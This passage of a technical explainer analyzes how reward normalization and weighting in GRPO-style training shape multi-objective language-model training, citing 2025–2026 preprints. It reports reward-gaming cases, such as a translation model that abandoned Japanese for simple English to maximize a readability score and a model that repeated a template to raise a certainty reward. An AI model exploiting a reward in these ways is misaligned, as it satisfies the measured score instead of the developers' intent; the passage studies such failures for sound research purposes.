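If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and reward i's correlation with the advantage is σᵢ/σ. Suppose rewards A and B both have a weight of 1, but A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has a standard deviation of 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) = 5.10, so A's correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10 = 0.20 and B's is 5/5.10 = 0.98. Squaring these correlations gives each reward's share of the variance in the advantage, which is 4% for A and 96% for B.

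If the rewards have weights, wᵢσᵢ replaces σᵢ in this calculation, so the effective weight of an uncorrelated reward in training is its weight times its standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the group's standard deviation, but this doesn't help, because the division scales all rewards by the same factor.

MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the normalized rewards. A and B now each have a standard deviation of 1 and their sum has a standard deviation of √2, so each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With K uncorrelated rewards, each correlation is 1/√K. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but in a real group of eight outputs, the standard deviations are rough estimates and the correlations vary from group to group.

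### The translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested both methods on translation from English into Japanese. The two rewards, weighted equally, were BLEURT, which measures how accurate a translation is, and jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. They trained three small language models on texts from a yearly translation competition and tested them on texts from a later year. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training. The table also shows the sum of the two rewards.

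| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | How often the judge preferred it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | – |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
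| Sarashina 2.2 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |

With GRPO, all three models gained readability and lost accuracy. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English, which earned 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. On the test texts, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its accuracy scores, depending on the type of text.

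But the sums in the table are higher with GRPO than with MO-GRPO for all three models. GRPO raised the sum of the two rewards, which was the objective the developers had set. The sum was a poor measure of translation quality because a large gain in readability could make up for writing in the wrong language.

Penalizing outputs in the wrong language worked about as well as normalizing the rewards in a second task, translation from English into Chinese with a different readability measure. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. This share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs in other languages, GRPO's share dropped to 1.2%. The judge then preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2% without the penalty. It preferred the MO-GRPO model in 71.7% of comparisons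 without the penalty and 74.0% with it.

The reward with the most variance doesn't always take over training. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the Japanese task with the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering accuracy. With Llama 3 8B, it raised readability by 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.02.

### Real differences and noise

A reward can vary because some outputs really are better than others or because the score contains random noise. In the translation task the difference was real, since simple English earned a higher readability score than Japanese. More careful training doesn't correct this kind of difference. Larger groups make the advantages more reliable, but when Ichihara and colleagues raised the group size for Sarashina from two to six, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. We would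 expect this if the problem lay in the sum itself.

Noise has a different effect, as their experiment with a simulated slot machine shows. The machine has 50 arms, and arm k has a fixed quality μₖ, drawn from a distribution with standard deviation 1. Each pull gives three rewards. The first is μₖ plus noise with standard deviation 10. The second is μₖ plus noise with standard deviation 1, minus a tenth of the first reward. The third is μₖ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The agents learned from groups of eight pulls. Averaged over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or failed to improve on the two less noisy rewards.

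The objectives in this experiment don't conflict. The expected rewards of an arm are μₖ, 0.9μₖ and μₖ, so all three rewards rank the arms in the same order, and the same arm is best for any positive weights. The noise only makes that arm harder to find. If the agent pulls all arms equally often, the real differences between arms in the plain sum have a standard deviation of 2.9, while the noise has one of about 9.1. After separate normalization in large groups, the standard deviations are about 1.6 for the real differences and 0.7 for the noise. Normalization helps because it reduces the influence of the noisiest reward, and the agent loses nothing because the other two rewards contain the same information.

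In other tasks, the noisy reward may be the only one that measures something important. Its standard deviation includes both real differences and noise. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, normalization divides the reward by about 10, which shrinks the real differences by the same factor. So normalization can favour a precise measure of something trivial over a noisy measure of something important.

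### What does a normalized sum maximize?

Normalization is older than GRPO. In 2016, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced PopArt, which keeps rescaling the values an agent learns to predict so that the agent can learn from rewards of very different sizes.

To see what separate normalization does to the objective, write μ_A and μ_B for the mean rewards in a group. The advantage of an output with rewards R_A and R_B is

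w_A(R_A − μ_A)/σ_A + w_B(R_B − μ_B)/σ_B = (w_A/σ_A)R_A + (w_B/σ_B)R_B − constant.

Normalizing each reward separately subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, σ. Subtracting the means shifts the weighted sum by the same constant for every output in the group, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Dividing by σ changes each reward's weight from w to w/σ. If A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has one of 5, equal weights now make one unit of A worth five units of B.

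Normalization can be a sensible default when the units are arbitrary, as they are for scores from a neural network. Ichihara and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks outputs, so a change of units can't accidentally let one reward take over. But if the units mean something, as prices do, normalization overrides the trade-off the developers intended. They also can't make a reward more important by scaling it up, so they have to set priorities with weights applied after normalization.

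*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates scale from priority in this way. The researchers trained a small model to summarize several documents at once, with one reward for covering the right topics and another for keeping to the right length. They measured each reward's standard deviation, σ, on about 5% of the training data and set each weight to 1/σ. They then doubled the weight on topics because they considered topics more important. The weights stayed fixed during training, so the model was still trained to maximize a single, known weighted sum.

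Fixed scales may be enough to prevent a takeover. Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each translation reward once, from older texts, and used those numbers to normalize it throughout training. Readability didn't take over, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. They still prefer MO-GRPO because it needs no separate measurement and because standard deviations differ between types of text, which could make training with fixed numbers unstable.

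### How normalizing each group can remove a good compromise

Normalizing within each group gives every prompt its own exchange rate between rewards. We can treat the two states in the running example as two prompts, since an action there affects only the immediate reward. In the second state, the agent chooses between (10, 1) and (5, 2). If it tries both equally often, A has a standard deviation of 2.5 and B has 0.5. After normalization, (10, 1) scores +1 on A and −1 on B, and (5, 2) scores −1 on A and +1 on B. In this state, gaining 5 units of A therefore counts as much as losing 1 unit of B.

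In the first state, the choice is between (1, 5) and (5, 1). Normalization also gives each option +1 on one objective and −1 on the other, so the scores cancel at equal weights. This happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of output and each is better on one objective, regardless of the size of the differences. If the agent tries one output more often, the scores change but still cancel at equal weights. At unequal weights, the agent favours the objective with the larger weight in both states, so it learns P3 if the weight on A is above 1/2 and P1 if it is below 1/2.

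So the agent never learns P2, the compromise that the ordinary weighted sum selects for any weight on A between 1/6 and 1/2. To gain A, the agent gives up less of the other reward in the second state than in the first, and normalization erases this difference. Dividing by fixed standard deviations would change the weights at which the best policy switches, but P2 would still be best for some range of weights.

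Cancellation may also explain the results of another test by Ichihara and colleagues. They trained two language models to follow general instructions, using one reward for answer quality, scored by a separate model, and another for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The two rewards conflict because the scoring model tends to rate longer answers higher. With GRPO, Llama's quality score rose from 5.26 to 5.56 and its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, Llama's scores barely changed, ending at 5.28 and 0.42.

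Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome because both rewards matter and improving one harms the other. That priority is defensible, but other developers might accept slightly worse lengths in exchange for better answers. The experiment measured only the two training rewards, so it doesn't show which model people would prefer.

### When a reward barely varies

The standard deviations also depend on the current model. If its outputs all start to get similar scores on A, σ_A shrinks, so w_A/σ_A grows and each remaining difference on A counts for more. For example, if σ_A falls from 5 to 0.5 while σ_B stays the same, a unit of A becomes worth ten times as many units of B, even though the weights have not changed.

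Normalization can magnify differences too small to matter. For example, if a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets half of them right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, normalization turns those rewards into +1 and −1. A second reward measures style, and seven answers score 0.90 while one of the wrong answers scores 0.91. The standard deviation of the style scores is only 0.0033, so normalization turns 0.91 into 2.65 and 0.90 into −0.38.

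With equal weights, the advantages are

wrong answer with style 0.91: −1 + 2.65 = 1.65

correct answer with style 0.90: 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

A difference of 0.01 in style therefore makes the update favour a wrong answer over all the correct ones. If the rewards were not normalized separately, the correct answers would score 1.90 and the wrong one 0.91. If all eight answers had the same style score, style would contribute nothing to the advantage.

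MO-GRPO's published code adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation, which prevents division by zero but barely limits the magnification. A larger constant would limit it more, but developers would then have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter. That depends on the units of the reward, which normalization was supposed to make irrelevant.

### How uneven the gradients can be

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much each of two rewards contributed to the gradient. The study trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem. One reward was the share of solutions that reached the same final answer. The other was the model's certainty, which is higher the further its next-word probabilities are from being equal. Both rewards had a weight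 of 0.5, but the agreement reward ranges from 0 to 1, while the certainty reward is on a scale that depends on the size of the vocabulary.

Joarder and colleagues compared normalizing the sum of the two rewards with normalizing each reward separately, and left the rest of the training unchanged. They split each update into one part for each reward and measured the size of each part's gradient with respect to the log probabilities of the words. The gradient from the certainty reward was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from the agreement reward throughout training when they normalized the sum, but the two were similar in size when they normalized each reward separately.

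Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalization and 69.4% without it. By training step 280, it was 67.2% with separate normalization and 46.5% without. The difference is large, but each number comes from a single run. Joarder and colleagues didn't try other weights, so we can't tell from their study whether a much smaller weight on certainty would have worked as well. It might have, judging by the formula w/σ and the fixed-scale test on translation.

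Balancing the rewards didn't make them good measures of correct reasoning. Both of these runs also used an extra penalty on the 2% of words most responsible for making the model's outputs less varied. Without that penalty, the model with separately normalized rewards fell from 56.6% on GSM8K at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260, whereas with it the model still scored 64.9% at step 340. Models trained on only one of the rewards, without the penalty, dropped to zero. The model trained on certainty repeated a short template without giving an answer, while the one trained on agreement wrote long solutions that arrived at the same few answers. Combining the rewards delayed the collapse because each reward penalized some of the failures the other encouraged.

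### Why normalization leaves the dents out of reach

If the standard deviations are fixed, normalization only replaces one set of positive weights with another, and no positive weights can select a policy in a dent in the Pareto front. If the standard deviations vary between groups, the same limit applies within each group. Suppose three outputs earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Normalizing each reward separately and adding the results with equal weights gives the first two outputs an advantage of 0.16 each and the third, a compromise, an advantage of −0.32, so the update makes the compromise less likely.

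Normalization also doesn't remove the trade-off between objectives. Kim and colleagues trained a model to turn recordings of musical notes into short computer programs that play the same music. They normalized two rewards separately, one for reproducing the notes and one for readable code. With the weight on the notes fixed at 1, raising the weight on readability made the code more readable but the music less faithful. They chose a weight of 0.5 for readability because higher weights reduced accuracy too much.

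The one exception is that a policy trained on many prompts can end up in a dent of the overall front. The exchange rate differs between prompts, so the policy may not be the best one for any single set of weights. In the running example, an agent would learn P4 if its weight on A, after normalization, were above 1/2 in the first state and below 1/6 in the second. But the standard deviations would produce this result by chance, and developers would have no direct way to ask for a particular compromise.

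## Why can the weights fail to steer training even after normalization?

Even when every reward has the same standard deviation, the weights can fail to control how much each objective counts. In several experiments from 2026, changing the weights had little effect, or the opposite of the intended one. One cause is that a model improves first on whichever reward is easiest to raise. Another is that rewards that rise and fall together have more influence than their weights alone would give them. The evidence comes from four preprints, and the models trained in them had at most 14 billion parameters.

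### What GDPO adds to separate normalization

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO can give very different outputs the same advantages because it adds up each output's rewards before normalizing. Suppose a model writes two outputs, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If one output earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better output earns both rewards, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a total reward of 1 and a total of 2.

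GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, as MO-GRPO does, so the advantages in the second case become −1.41 and 1.41. It then multiplies the normalized rewards by their weights, adds them, and normalizes the sums across all the prompts in the training batch. This last step keeps the advantages about the same size however many rewards the developers add. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

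Normalizing each reward separately can still erase differences between outputs. If two of three outputs earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, all three totals are equal and GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights. Liu and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO's advantages are not zero, which is true only for each reward taken alone.

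The first test of GDPO was tool calling, in which a model calls software functions with the right names and inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format of the output. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and averaged five runs for each method. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format on a standard test, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. On the model with 3 billion parameters, the gains shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The smaller model never learned the format when trained with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation.

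### The easy reward goes first

In the next experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition maths problems with two competing rewards of equal weight: 1 for a correct answer and 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model's length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell. The length reward is easier to earn, because a model can shorten any answer by stopping sooner but has to solve the problem to get it right. Correctness later recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it started to decline again after about 400 steps.

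Lowering the weight on length can have little effect until the cut is large. Liu and colleagues tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping the weight on correctness at 1, and tested the model on AIME, a difficult American maths competition. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with GDPO and 0.4 with GRPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

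Liu and colleagues explain that the weights fail when they don't differ enough to make up for the gap in difficulty between the objectives. The formula for the advantage shows one way this can happen. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong but some are short, only the length reward varies, so any positive weight on it pushes the model towards shorter answers. With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a length weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. Such groups may have been rare in this experiment, though, because the training also used dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose answers offer no useful comparison.

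### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues had more success with a conditional reward, which pays for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, with a length weight of 1:

| Training | Length reward goes to | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
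| GRPO | All short answers | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | All short answers | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weights also began to steer training. As Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily with both methods.

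The 4.6-point gain in accuracy on AIME is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, so the gain equals about one and a half problems. The paper also gives only a single figure for each setting. On the four other maths tests, the conditional reward changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and 1.9 points.

To see what the conditional reward changes, let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let l be 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, and let w be the length weight. The total reward changes from c + wl to c + wcl:

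| Answer | Original total | Conditional total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

In a weighted sum of c and l, being short adds the same amount to every answer. In the conditional total, it adds w to a correct answer and nothing to a wrong one, so no choice of weights on the original two rewards gives the conditional total. The average conditional total can't be calculated from the averages of the two rewards either. Suppose half of one model's answers are correct and short, and the other half are wrong and long. Half of another model's answers are correct and long, and the other half are wrong and short. Both models have the value vector (0.5, 0.5), so every weighted sum gives them the same score. But the conditional total averages 0.5 + 0.5w for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

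The new total is still a weighted sum of two rewards, c and the product cl, so standard algorithms can maximize it. The developers have replaced one objective instead of adjusting its weight. The replacement also removes the problem with hard prompts, since short wrong answers no longer earn any reward.

But the original weights may have been working better than Liu and colleagues suggest. Take the two GDPO models in the table and score both by the original total, accuracy plus w times the share of short answers:

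trained on all short answers: 0.531 + 0.998w

trained on correct short answers: 0.577 + 0.877w.

The first model scores higher whenever w is above 0.38. So a model that gives up accuracy for brevity earns a higher weighted reward at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, but not at 0.25. A switching weight between 0.25 and 0.5 would produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found. The calculation is rough, because the models trained on other problems and GDPO also rescales the rewards. The same calculation gives a switching weight of 0.11 for the two GRPO models, yet GRPO's overlong answers also increased at 0.25, so the switching weight can be only part of the explanation.

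Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with one reward for passing tests and a conditional reward for length. Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, cut GDPO's share of faulty programs on a set of programming contest problems from 13.2% to 2.5%, while its pass rate stayed at about 66%. GRPO with the same three rewards had the same pass rate but slightly more faulty programs and overlong answers.

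### Can a heavier weight lower its own objective?

If an agent always finds the best policy, raising the weight on one objective can never lower the return on that objective. Let X be the best policy at the old weights and Y the best policy after the weight on objective A goes up by d. X scores at least as high as Y at the old weights, and Y scores at least as high as X at the new ones. The new weight changes each policy's score only by d times its return on A, so Y must return at least as much on A as X does. In the running example, the return on A goes from 4 to 6.5 to 12.5 as its weight rises.

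Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in most of their main comparisons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowcharts. Three automatic scores from 0 to 1 measured whether a flowchart followed the rules of the notation, how easy it was to read, and how closely it matched a reference flowchart. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on examples, then trained it with equal weights or with three times as much weight on one score:

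| Model | Score with triple weight | Result with equal weights | Result with triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Rules | 0.926 | 0.662 |
| Llama | Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 |
| Llama | Match | 0.594 | 0.564 |
| Qwen | Rules | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Qwen | Readability | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Qwen | Match | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Only Qwen's readability rose. With triple weight on the rules, Llama settled into producing similar flowcharts that broke them. The proof above says that a trade-off between objectives can't cause a drop like this, so training must have failed to find the best policy. (The reward also included a fixed penalty for invalid flowcharts, which complicates the comparison, but Llama produced more of those too.)

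Rombach and colleagues attribute the weights' failure to differences in how easily a model can improve each score. Readability is the easiest, since the model can always produce a simpler flowchart. Qwen's readability rose under all three triple weights, and it rose most when the extra weight was on matching the reference. They also suggest that a dominant score gives training little information when the flowcharts in a group hardly differ on it. Their method normalizes the total rather than each score, so unequal variance may also have contributed.

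Chance may also explain a good part of these results. Rombach and colleagues ran the equal-weight training twice, using two programs that compute the same reward, and Llama's score for following the rules was 0.926 in one run and 0.869 in the other. When they repeated the experiment without the initial fine-tuning, tripling an objective's weight raised that objective's score in five of six cases compared with one equal-weight run, but in only three of six compared with the other. Llama's fall to 0.662 is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but the smaller differences are weak evidence that heavier weights backfire in general.

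### How correlated rewards count twice

Making one reward conditional on another tends to make the two rise and fall together, as when a model earns the length reward only for correct answers. Normalizing the rewards separately doesn't remove this correlation. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, examine how it affects the weights.

In the extreme case, two normalized rewards are identical. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, their weighted sum is 1.5 times either reward, so whatever they both measure has a weight of 1.5, which nobody chose. This is the same double counting as in the example of the car with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs.

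To measure the effect, Olaleye and colleagues split the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and calculate the weight the sum gives each one. When two rewards have a correlation of 0.64, roughly the average in their two-reward runs, weights of 1 and 0.5 act like 1.11 and 0.81. The lighter reward then counts almost three quarters as much as the heavier one, instead of the intended half.

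The weights form a vector with one coordinate for each reward, and the angle between the intended and effective vectors shows how far correlation has shifted the priorities. The angle was 9.6 degrees with two rewards, 16.0 with three and 20.7 with four. These angles are based on correlations across whole training batches. GDPO normalizes within each prompt's group of outputs, where the correlations may differ, but Olaleye and colleagues did not measure them there. Most of the correlation arose because the secondary rewards were conditional, meaning each was zero unless the accuracy reward was positive.

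Whether correlation between rewards needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that it needs no correction if the weights are exchange rates between the rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a tidy one is worth 0.5, an answer that is both should earn 1.5, however often the two occur together. The correction makes sense only if each weight applies to what its reward measures beyond the others.

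### A correction that can reverse a reward

Their method, WAS-PO, whitens the normalized rewards before adding them, which means replacing them with the uncorrelated components. Each component is one reward minus part of the other, so whitening reduces the weight on what the rewards share. At a correlation of 0.64, giving the components weights of 1 and 0.5 is equivalent to giving the normalized rewards weights of 1.00 and 0.17.

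At higher correlations, the lighter reward's weight falls below zero. If the two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger than b, the weight that whitening puts on the lighter reward is

½[(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)].

As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit while the first barely changes. The result is negative when the second fraction is larger, and squaring both and rearranging gives the condition

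ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²).

The threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and falls to 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. If the weights are equal, the second fraction is zero and no reversal occurs.

Olaleye and colleagues saw this reversal in a test on school maths problems. Accuracy had a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3, and the model could earn the format reward only when its answer was correct. Early in training, the correlation was about 0.98, which turned the weights into 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. Correct answers in the wrong format therefore received the largest advantages. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Dropping the format didn't reduce the accuracy reward, because the answer checker took the last number if it found no formatted answer.

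The main experiments used tool calling. Here is how WAS-PO compared with GDPO and GRPO, where training reward is the weighted total averaged over all training steps and test accuracy comes from prompts the model had not trained on:

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Test accuracy, GRPO | Test accuracy, GDPO | Test accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
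| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO earned almost 4% more training reward than GDPO, but its test accuracy was no better in any setting. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy. They advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or at least not to whiten them.

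These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Olaleye and colleagues trained it seven times per method with two or three rewards and three times with four, and they tested only two of the three four-reward runs. Besides whitening, WAS-PO also normalizes across the batch instead of within each prompt's group, and nobody has tested the two changes separately with three or four rewards. So the higher training reward may not come from the whitening. The table also weakens the case for GDPO, which beat GRPO on test accuracy only with three rewards.

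### What is lost when objectives disagree?

Negative correlation causes a different problem. If an action is good for one objective and bad for another, its advantages have opposite signs and partly cancel when added. Ambadkar and colleagues report that, in their control tasks, adding the weighted advantages removed up to 50 to 65% of their combined size. The objectives' gradients often agreed early in training, when the agent was still learning basic skills, and opposed each other more as it approached the Pareto front. This is expected, because no small change to a Pareto-optimal policy can improve every objective.

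An update can be correct even when gains and losses on different objectives nearly cancel. If an action gains 1 on one objective and loses 0.9 on another, and the weights are equal, the action is only slightly better than average. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that adding the advantages before or after computing the update gives the same gradient, except when a safeguard called clipping is active. Clipping stops an update from raising an action's probability further once it has risen by a set amount, typically 20%, and it limits decreases in the same way.

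In the example, the weighted advantage is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05. If the action's probability has already passed the upper limit, the order of adding and clipping matters. When the agent adds the weighted advantages first, the total is positive, so clipping blocks the whole update. When it clips each objective separately and then adds, clipping blocks only the positive part, and the remaining −0.45 makes the action less likely. Ambadkar and colleagues regard this as a useful signal that is lost by adding first. But the action is still slightly better than average under the weighted sum, so making it less likely conflicts with the chosen weights. Doing so may still help by keeping updates small, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

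In their experiments, clipping each objective separately did better. They compared three versions of their method on three simulated robots with two objectives, and scored each version by the hypervolume of the policies it found. On the humanoid robot, the score was 150,000 when the agent added the advantages first, 267,000 when it normalized each objective before adding, and 376,000 when it clipped each objective before adding. The order was the same on the other two robots, but the differences were much smaller. On the one-legged Hopper, the scores ranged from 123,000 to 130,000.

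Each figure is an average of five runs with small neural networks (two layers of 64 units), so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models. The gain could not have appeared in the language model experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, which used each batch for a single update. The probabilities had not changed before that update, so clipping never became active.

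## When is a weighted sum the right rule?

A weighted sum does what its designer wants if the designer would always trade one objective for another at the same rate. Market prices create such rates, and some theorists argue that any rational goal must resemble a weighted sum. Requirements such as "at least 5 units of B" don't fit this pattern, although each implies a set of weights.

### Objectives with prices

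Suppose a company sells the A and B that the agent in the running example produces. A sells for 1 euro per unit, B sells for p euros, and the company is too small to affect either price. Its income is the weighted sum A + pB. The best policy is P3 when p is below 1, P2 when p is between 1 and 5, and P1 when p is above 5.

Dents and crowding out don't harm this company, because it only wants to earn as much money as possible. Jumps don't harm it either. The agent switches from P3 to P2 when p passes 1, but both policies earn 14.5 euros at that price.

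If prices change every day, retraining the agent each time may take too long. Roijers and colleagues recommend computing in advance a set of policies that contains a best policy for every possible price. Here the company needs only P1, P2 and P3, and can pick one each morning.

Fixed weights can also approximate other preferences when the changes are small. Suppose someone values the product of A and B and currently has 10 of each. One more unit of either adds 10 to the product, so equal weights are right for small changes. With equal weights, (11, 9.5) scores higher than (10, 10), which is correct because the product rises from 100 to 104.5. But (20, 1) also scores higher, because its sum is 21 instead of 20, although its product is only 20.

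Prices are harder to justify for things that nobody buys or sells. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. Planners could estimate the loss from the fall in nearby house prices, but committee members with different preferences may not agree on that number.

### Can one reward express every goal?

The reward hypothesis, which says that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, seems to support the weighted sum even without prices. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They also propose a separate hypothesis about intelligence, that an agent maximizing one reward in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, language, social skills and other abilities because it needs them. For example, a squirrel that only minimizes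 hunger still has to recognize nuts and remember where it hid them.

The program AlphaZero learned the board game Go with a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else. It learned to balance territory against influence over the rest of the board, although nobody had set a weight for either. This supports using a single reward for winning, but not a fixed weighted sum of territory and influence, because the value of each depends on the position. A designer who can measure the final goal can reward it directly and let the agent work out the trade-offs.

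Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that many agents have no such final goal. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but give several reasons for keeping rewards separate:

- A weighted sum misses policies in dents in the Pareto front, and no single number can represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority.
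- An agent that sees only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately.
- Animals have several drives. The brain may compare food and water in a common currency, but the exchange rate changes with hunger and thirst.
- People can see which trade-off led to a bad decision, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar trade-off can ask a human or shut down safely.

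The evidence from animals counts against fixed weights more than against a single reward, because a single reward function could give a higher reward for food when the animal is hungry. The argument about changing priorities is stronger, and it applies even to the company with daily prices. The company's overall goal is a weighted sum, but it still needs to know the returns on A and B separately.

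The two groups also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case and argue that solutions to special cases usually don't generalize. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, help to resolve this by working out what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as a preference between possible histories of the agent, including gambles between histories. They prove that a single reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

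1. *Completeness.* Any two options are comparable. Being indifferent is allowed, but having no view is not.
2. *Transitivity.* Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
3. *Independence.* Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. *Continuity.* If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
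5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. They guarantee a utility function, which assigns a number to each history so that the best gamble has the highest average. A designer could then reward the agent at each step for the change in utility, but calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history. The fifth axiom removes the need to remember it. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

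Even when a suitable reward exists, it need not be a weighted sum of the designer's original rewards. For example, an agent will learn P4 if it gets a reward of 1 whenever it takes P4's action and 0 otherwise. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate note that a reward like this can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. But the designer has to know the policy already, and the reward doesn't rank the other policies sensibly. Skalse and Abate therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly. They prove that if the designer's ranking depends only on expected returns under those original rewards, such a reward exists only if a weighted sum gives the same ranking.

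### Harsanyi's theorem

That result resembles a much older theorem about groups of people. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities under three conditions:

- each member maximizes expected utility;
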